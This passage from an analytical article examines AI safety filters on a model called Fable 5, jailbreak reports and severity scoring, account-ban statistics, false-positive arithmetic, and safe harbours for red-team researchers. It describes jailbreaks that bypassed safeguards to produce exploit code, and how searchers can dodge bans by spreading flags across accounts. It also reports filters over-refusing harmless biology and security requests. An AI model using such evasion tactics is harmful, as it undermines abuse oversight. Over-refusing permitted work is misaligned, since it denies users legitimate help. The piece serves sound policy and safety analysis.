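- Benign uses, such as debugging and secure coding. The filter isn't meant to block these, but sometimes does.

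Anthropic set a much larger safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and at first it blocked almost everything in biology. The day after the launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and got a downgrade. The same question worked by the time the article appeared.

A wide margin also makes a flag weaker evidence against the person who triggered it. If the filter is designed to block many harmless requests, most of the people it flags may be honest, and a company that counts those flags towards a ban will ban more honest people. A company could avoid this by counting only flags for requests well beyond the margin.

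### The jailbreak report and the withdrawal

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the bypass a narrow potential jailbreak and said the government had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic later reported that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model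 it tested could write the same exploit code.

According to CNAS, officials described the finding as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", and acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix it and disable access. Anthropic says that after the dispute, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Their assessment supports Anthropic's view of the filter as a whole, but it doesn't settle whether officials acted reasonably on what they knew on June 12.

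The episode shows that a successful search for a gap can harm people who had no part in it. Customers lost access to the model for nearly three weeks. When it returned, it had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If a narrow jailbreak can lead to a recall, a company also has a reason to make its safety margin much wider than the danger requires.

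### Later changes to the filters

Anthropic did not say how many extra false positives the new cyber classifier produced. But it left early cyber refusals free when it resumed billing in September, which suggests that this classifier still produced more false positives than the filters for the billed categories.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reported that an update to the biology filter had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. After the update, users could ask about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions.

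The number of fallbacks fell by 85%, but this doesn't show what share of the remaining ones are mistakes. That share also depends on what counts as a mistake. Anthropic describes a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's intended scope, which still includes virology, toxicology and molecular design. If the filter sends a vaccine researcher's legitimate question about growing a virus to a weaker model, this isn't a false positive by Anthropic's definition, although the request is harmless. The published false positive rate can therefore be low even though the filter, as Anthropic acknowledged in August, made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

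### Making jailbreaks expensive and short-lived

Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every jailbreak. It says it aims to make each one either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to monitor use closely enough to shut down successful attacks quickly. For this reason, it requires all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models to be retained for 30 days, even for business customers. This lets it check query histories for attacks by customers whose contracts would otherwise rule out retention, but it also reduces privacy somewhat.

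The system card gives some idea of the effort involved. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts against a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar cyber safeguards, and Anthropic estimates that this took about 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two that worked on single, simpler tasks. They couldn't use the API, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks.

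Experts made faster progress. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions about hacking in a few hours. It extended this to some longer tasks in about two more days, though not reliably. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent five days adapting an earlier jailbreak to exploit a Firefox flaw. It then tried the UK institute's automated method for about five more days and found no universal jailbreak.

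At the $15,000 a month assumed earlier for a skilled researcher, five working days cost about $3,600. A criminal group that expects to earn millions from ransomware can easily afford that, but the cost per day of use depends on how long the jailbreak works. It is $40 if the jailbreak works for 90 days and $3,600 if Anthropic shuts it down after one day. Quick detection can therefore raise the cost per day far more than a moderately stronger filter can, though it does less against someone who needs only one answer.

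### Scoring a jailbreak by how easily others can find it

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. (CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity.) Each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The level depends on four scores:

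- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth: how many different tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

A technique gets the full discoverability score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It scores zero if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted person reports it and keeps it confidential. The effort of searching also affects the score for ease of weaponization, because a jailbreak that needs many retries scores lower than one that works on the first or second try.

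A discoverability score can change as soon as someone posts the technique online. CNAS proposes a similar measure, "diffusion", which is based on how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak and distinguishes publishing a general technique from publishing a ready-made prompt.

If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, the draft scale rates it CJS-0, however easy it is to find. Anthropic said that weaker models could do the same things as those described in the Amazon report. If so, the reported jailbreak would probably rate at or near the bottom of the scale. Officials who believed that it gave attackers something new would have rated it higher. A shared scale would not have ended the disagreement, but it would have helped both sides focus on whether the jailbreak added any capability, which they could test.

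Hiding a filter's decisions could make gaps harder to find, but it would also hinder people who look for gaps in order to report them. Anthropic wants to find serious jailbreaks before criminals do and has opened a programme for outside researchers to submit them. A company could show the filter's decisions only to registered testers, but it would then get fewer reports from users who find gaps by accident.

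## Anthropic's account bans: errors, appeals and harm to legitimate users

When Anthropic bans an account by mistake, the user loses everything connected to it and has to persuade the company to reverse the decision, whereas a user whose harmless request is blocked by a filter can reword it or ask another model. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses, but these figures don't show how many banned users did nothing wrong.

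### Bans, appeals and reversals since 2024

Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The number rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. For January to June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts.

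| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.4% |

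Overturned bans increased about 25-fold between the last two periods, much faster than bans or appeals. The totals don't show whether Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026, or whether its reviewers became better at finding them or more willing to give people a second chance.

### Why the figures don't give an error rate

The 0.4% and 10.6% figures don't measure the share of bans that were wrong, because Anthropic received only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in early 2026, and nobody knows how many of the people who didn't appeal were innocent.

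Suppose reviewers overturned every wrongful ban that someone appealed, and no others. If half of the innocent people appealed, there were 84,000 wrongful bans, or 0.7% of all bans. If innocent people were no more likely to appeal than anyone else, there were about 1.2 million, or 10.6%. People who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, so the second estimate is probably too high, but it is consistent with the published figures. Reviewers also make mistakes, and some appeals may still have been pending when the period ended.

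Many bans have nothing to do with filters. In its help article on warnings and appeals, Anthropic lists three reasons for a ban: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and violating the terms of service. Someone who creates an account from an unsupported location can be banned even if they ask only about cooking. That ban would be correct under Anthropic's policy and could not be used to judge a filter's accuracy.

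Regional enforcement may account for part of the increase. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025), Anthropic complained that businesses from restricted regions, including China, were still getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. The company's description of its ban figures mentioned only Usage Policy violations in August 2025, but by January 2026 it also included violations of the consumer terms, commercial terms and regional policy. The later totals may therefore cover more kinds of ban than the earlier ones, and Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason.

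The figures also count accounts rather than people. One person who opens 500 replacement accounts and loses them all adds 500 bans and perhaps no appeals, which makes the share of overturned bans look smaller. Anthropic acknowledged the problem of replacement accounts in the filing for its planned share sale. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic estimated in the filing that customers who broke the rules had provided 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic expanded its enforcement in August and September, after the period covered by the latest ban figures.

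Anthropic could measure its error rate by having staff review a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed. If 1% of bans were wrong, a sample of 10,000 would usually give an estimate between 0.8% and 1.2%. Publishing the results separately for each ban reason would show whether filter mistakes caused a large share of the wrongful bans.

### How a limit on flags bans honest users

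A low false positive rate can still lead to many wrongful bans if a company acts after only a few flags. Suppose a user sends 1,000 harmless requests a month, and three flags in a month bring a ban. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the user gets half a flag a month on average. If every request has the same independent chance of a flag, the chance of exactly *k* flags in a month is close to:

e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

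Here *m* is the average number of flags. With *m* = 0.5, about 60.7% of users get no flags, 30.3% get one and 7.6% get two. The remaining 1.4% get three or more and lose their accounts. Among a million such users, that is about 14,000 wrongful bans a month.

The 0.05% figure is the upper limit for Anthropic's newer classifier across all traffic. A biologist or security tester could plausibly face a rate of 1%, since even the more permissive of the two OpenAI models SecureBio tested refused about 1% of harmless biology requests.

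| False positive rate | Average flags a month | Users banned each month at three flags | Users banned each month at ten flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 1.4% | close to zero |
| 1% | 10 | 99.7% | 54% |

Raising the limit to ten flags would protect almost all ordinary users, but more than half of the specialists would still lose their accounts in the first month. A limit high enough to protect the specialists would also give a searcher more attempts per account.

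Real flags are not independent, because one mistake can produce several flags within minutes. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude was blocking security researchers who looked for software vulnerabilities. Once the filter had classified something in a conversation as a violation, it could reject even a simple follow-up message, and the researcher had to start a new session.

If ordinary users still averaged half a flag a month but the flags always came in groups of three, each user would get a group about once every six months. One group is enough for a ban under the three-flag rule, so the share of ordinary users banned each month would rise from 1.4% to about 15%, even though the filter would make as many mistakes as before. If each group came from a single conversation, counting at most one flag per conversation would reduce the share to less than 0.1%.

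Clustering in groups of three lowers the share of specialists who reach ten flags in a month from 54% to about 43%, because more of the flags fall on the same people.

Pooling flags across a business has a larger effect. Anthropic links warnings for API customers to thresholds for the whole account. If a company with 60 employees sends 60,000 harmless requests a month at a false positive rate of 0.05%, it gets about 30 flags. A limit of ten flags would be very safe for one employee but would almost certainly get the company banned. A limit based on the share of requests flagged would avoid penalizing companies for sending more requests, but a searcher can lower that share by sending harmless requests, as the image attacks showed.

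### When a whole company loses access

On April 17, 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reported that staff relied on Claude in their daily work and that Belo could appeal only through a Google Form. Business Today's *"Never put all your eggs in one basket," fintech CTO warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's email referred to "a high volume of signals" that violated its Usage Policy but did not explain which rule Belo had broken.

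Pato Molina, a Belo executive, complained on X after Anthropic suspended the company's access to Claude. Employees had lost their software integrations, the custom skills they had given Claude, and their past conversations. Anthropic restored access after about 15 hours and said the suspension had been a false positive. Tom's Hardware could not establish whether Anthropic had found the mistake through its normal process or because of the publicity. Other users replied to Molina that they had been submitting the same form for months without success.

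A user without Molina's audience may wait longer. In the forum post *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme, an employee of an agricultural technology company, described a suspension that affected about 70 users and said they had heard nothing a day and a half after appealing. The post is anonymous and gives only one side. It also says that the company's separate API account kept working and that the company received a renewal bill for it, but administrators couldn't check the account's usage or billing because Anthropic had banned their email addresses.

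If that account is accurate, the suspension also made little sense as a safety measure, because anyone at the company with an API key could still send requests to Claude, and the administrators who might have investigated them couldn't see what was happening.

A short suspension can cost an honest company more than a ban costs an attacker. If each of Belo's 60 employees lost four hours of work worth $50 an hour, the company lost $12,000. At $1 per replacement account, an attacker could replace 12,000 banned accounts for the same amount. Businesses can protect themselves by keeping a second AI provider, but Molina pointed out that this means training staff on both systems and maintaining more integrations.

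According to Anthropic's current help article, banned users can log in to export their data, although Anthropic may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation. If Anthropic pauses an organisation because of unusual activity, members whose own accounts are in good standing can use the notification screen to request a review. But exported conversations don't replace a working integration, and Anthropic warns that replies to appeals are taking longer than normal.

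### Avoiding subjects that might bring a ban

People who keep their accounts may also change what they ask. The agricultural employee wondered whether conversations about fertilizer or GPS satellites had caused the suspension, and wrote that banning without warning "makes every move dangerous". Fertilizer is obviously linked to explosives, but someone at an agricultural company can hardly avoid discussing it.

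There is somewhat more evidence about researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports observations from informal discussions among people who test AI systems. Some researchers delayed or narrowed their work because they feared losing their accounts. They might study a milder attack instead of a more dangerous one, or share a finding only with close contacts. Many waited to see what happened to the first people who did similar work before starting their own.

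These discussions can't show how common self-censorship is. As Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, everyone they spoke to had chosen to do safety research, so the sample left out anyone the risk had deterred completely. That could make the problem look smaller than it is. But the paper argues for protecting researchers, and its contributors may have been more likely to remember cases that supported its argument.

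Self-censorship is hard to see in a company's own records because an unasked question produces no flag or appeal. If flags fall after enforcement becomes stricter, the reason could be that toxicologists have taken their questions elsewhere, not that attackers have stopped.

### A safe harbour for people who test filters

A researcher looking for gaps to report behaves much like an attacker until they report one. Both may send hundreds of harmful requests, vary the wording and accumulate many flags. A ban may deter the researcher more, because an attacker can buy another account, while a university researcher needs the original one for other work and can't openly break the rules against replacement accounts.

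Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the case they described, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted pictures, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or refund. The suspensions soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it harder to open new accounts.

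The paper proposes two voluntary commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. These rules typically require testers to report a flaw promptly, respect other people's privacy and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize these testers' accounts, and would restore any it had suspended by mistake.

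Longpre and colleagues say the protection depends on what people do, judged afterwards, so attackers could not get it just by claiming to be researchers. Someone who finds a jailbreak and sells it would have no protection.

This answer works better for lawsuits than for bans. A court can decide after the facts are known, but a company receiving a stream of weapons requests has to decide whether to leave the account open before it knows how the sender will use the answers. The paper therefore also suggests that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance. Each institution would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Independent institutions might also approve critics whom a company would prefer to exclude. For companies unwilling to give up control over access, the paper recommends an appeals process with published criteria and outcomes.

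### What companies have adopted since 2024

OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter in March 2024 asking companies for such protections, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

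HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Organisations that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action against it, make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party sues them. This comes close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but the announced commitments don't include an explicit promise to keep a researcher's account open.

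The framework is voluntary, and the largest AI developers still decide who tests their models. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI selects members of its testing network by application and commissions their work, which for some amounts to only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. One demonstration can prove a conventional software flaw, but showing that a jailbreak is universal requires many harmful requests on different subjects, so the limit suits filters less well.

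*Frontier AI Auditing*, also from January 2026, still recommended protecting researchers and auditors from account suspensions. It pointed out that companies can act without waiting for legislation by publishing testing permissions and promising not to retaliate against people who report problems.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty gives testers permission as well as a reward, but usually only for the tests that the company wants. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems, which anyone can apply to join. It covers ways of evading account bans and of manipulating the signals that OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account. It excludes jailbreaks, which testers usually have to report through a private programme.

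One such programme covers biology. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned an earlier contest into a continuing bounty and doubled the top reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Participants must apply, already have a ChatGPT account, and sign a nondisclosure agreement. These conditions are reasonable for a technique that could help someone make a biological weapon, but they also let OpenAI choose the testers and restrict what they publish, so the programme is a poor substitute for independent research.

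Bounties can help a company tell testers from attackers. Anthropic requires researchers in its HackerOne programme to create accounts with a HackerOne email address and label their traffic with their username. Staff who see suspicious requests from such an account can check whether the tests were authorized. But the company could treat labelled accounts differently, and then the results wouldn't show how the filter and its penalties work for ordinary users.

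Security professionals can also apply for fewer restrictions on their everyday work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels, and the lowest covers tasks such as analysing malware and checking reported vulnerabilities. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can apply after an identity check, but Anthropic currently offers individuals only the lowest level. Authorized attacks on a client's network fall under the second level, so a self-employed tester may still trigger flags that an employee of an approved firm would avoid. Members must still follow the full Usage Policy, and the programme is meant for testing other people's software rather than Anthropic's filters.

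### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, gives users some rights when a company suspends them. Its requirements depend on what the service does with users' content.

Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. If a hosting service suspends or closes an account because the user's content was illegal or broke its terms, it must give clear and specific reasons. The reasons must include the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke, any use of automated systems, and the ways to challenge it.

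Articles 20 and 23 apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also distribute users' content to the public. Small companies are generally exempt. Under Article 20, a platform must let users complain for free for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the response, so software can't decide the complaint alone. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision isn't binding.

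Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and after a warning. Platforms must consider the number of illegal items, their share of everything the user posted, how serious they were and, where possible, what the user intended. A limit of three flags would reflect only the first factor. The article does not stop platforms from suspending people for other violations of their own terms, and it does not require a warning for those suspensions.

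These definitions are hard to apply to AI services. A website where people publish AI-generated pictures is probably an online platform. A private conversation with a chatbot isn't distributed to the public, so Articles 20 and 23 would not normally cover it. Article 17 might, if saving someone's chat history counts as hosting, which is debatable. Article 17 is even less likely to cover an API that processes a request and keeps nothing.

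Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accepts that the law covers "some aspects" of Claude.ai and says that others fall outside it. If Anthropic banned a biologist in Paris over questions in a private chat, the biologist therefore might not have a right to detailed reasons for the ban, and probably couldn't rely on the law's complaint rules for platforms.

Belo is in Argentina, and the law protects users in the EU. If Article 17 had applied, Anthropic's email probably wouldn't have met its requirements. Anthropic disclosed that automated systems were involved and explained how to appeal, but a customer can't learn from "a high volume of signals" what happened or which rule it broke.

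### Strikes that expire and suspensions that end

A company can reduce the harm from false positives without making its filter more accurate, such as by letting old flags expire. In the earlier example, an ordinary user with a 0.05% false positive rate had a 1.4% chance of reaching three flags in a month. The user's chance of a ban within a year is about 16% if the count resets every month, but about 94% if flags never expire, because the user collects an average of six over the year.

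With a limit of ten flags, the chance over a year is about 8% if flags never expire and close to zero if they expire monthly. Expiry also gives searchers more attempts, since someone who stops at nine flags a month can collect 108 a year on each account. But an automated search that needed 330,000 flags, as in the example based on the UK AI Security Institute's work, would still need about 3,000 accounts for a full year.

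Temporary suspensions reduce the harm from each mistake. OpenAI now lists temporary suspensions, which users can appeal, alongside warnings and permanent closures. Suppose a company pauses an account for a day after every ten flags instead of banning it. A biologist who gets ten false positives a month would lose about one day of access a month, rather than face a 54% chance of losing the account.

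For the automated search, 330,000 flags would mean 33,000 one-day pauses. A searcher with 100 accounts would need about 330 days, during which the company could change the filter or notice the pattern, so pauses work best against searchers who are short of time. Permanent bans work best against searchers who are short of money, because they would have to buy 33,000 accounts, though they could finish the search as quickly as they could replace the accounts.

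### Human review

The more decisions there are, the harder it is for people to check them before they take effect. If each review took five minutes, checking all 11.4 million bans from early 2026 would have taken 950,000 hours, or about 950 people working full time for six months. Checking only the 398,000 appeals would have taken about 33,000 hours, or about 33 people for the same period. At $50 an hour, checking all the bans would have cost about $48 million, and checking only the appeals about $1.7 million.

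A company of Anthropic's size could probably afford to review every appeal promptly, even if difficult cases take much longer than five minutes. Reviewing every ban in advance would be wasteful, since many accounts belong to people who open them in bulk. A company could reserve advance review for established customers and for suspensions that affect a whole organisation. A reviewer who looked at Belo before the suspension might have noticed the mistake, or could at least have identified the individual accounts that caused concern.

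Google uses automated systems and human review to find misuse of its AI products. It notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict them after repeated ones, but they have a right to appeal. The restriction can apply to the AI products or to the person's Google account. Restricting the account is a much heavier penalty, because many people also use it for unrelated email, documents and photographs.

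### Penalties that depend on the danger

It seems reasonable to count a request for help with a weapon more heavily than a request for an insulting poem, because it can do more harm. Suppose a company gives one point for a flag on a mild subject and five for a flag on biological weapons, and bans users at ten points. Someone testing the chatbot with rude requests would be banned after ten flags, and someone asking about pathogens after two.

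Under this rule, almost every honest biologist would lose their account within the first month, because they would each have ten false positives a month, nearly all in the heavily weighted category. A filter with a wide safety margin would make this worse.

Anthropic could weight each flag by the strength of the evidence as well as the danger of the subject. A request to make a known pathogen more transmissible might count for five points, and an ambiguous question about growing a virus for half a point or none. It could also limit the penalty to the subject that raised the flags. A biologist with too many flags would lose access to advanced biology help until someone reviewed the case, but could still use Claude to write code, edit a grant application or correspond with colleagues. An attacker would also lose that help, but one who could easily open another account would get it back.
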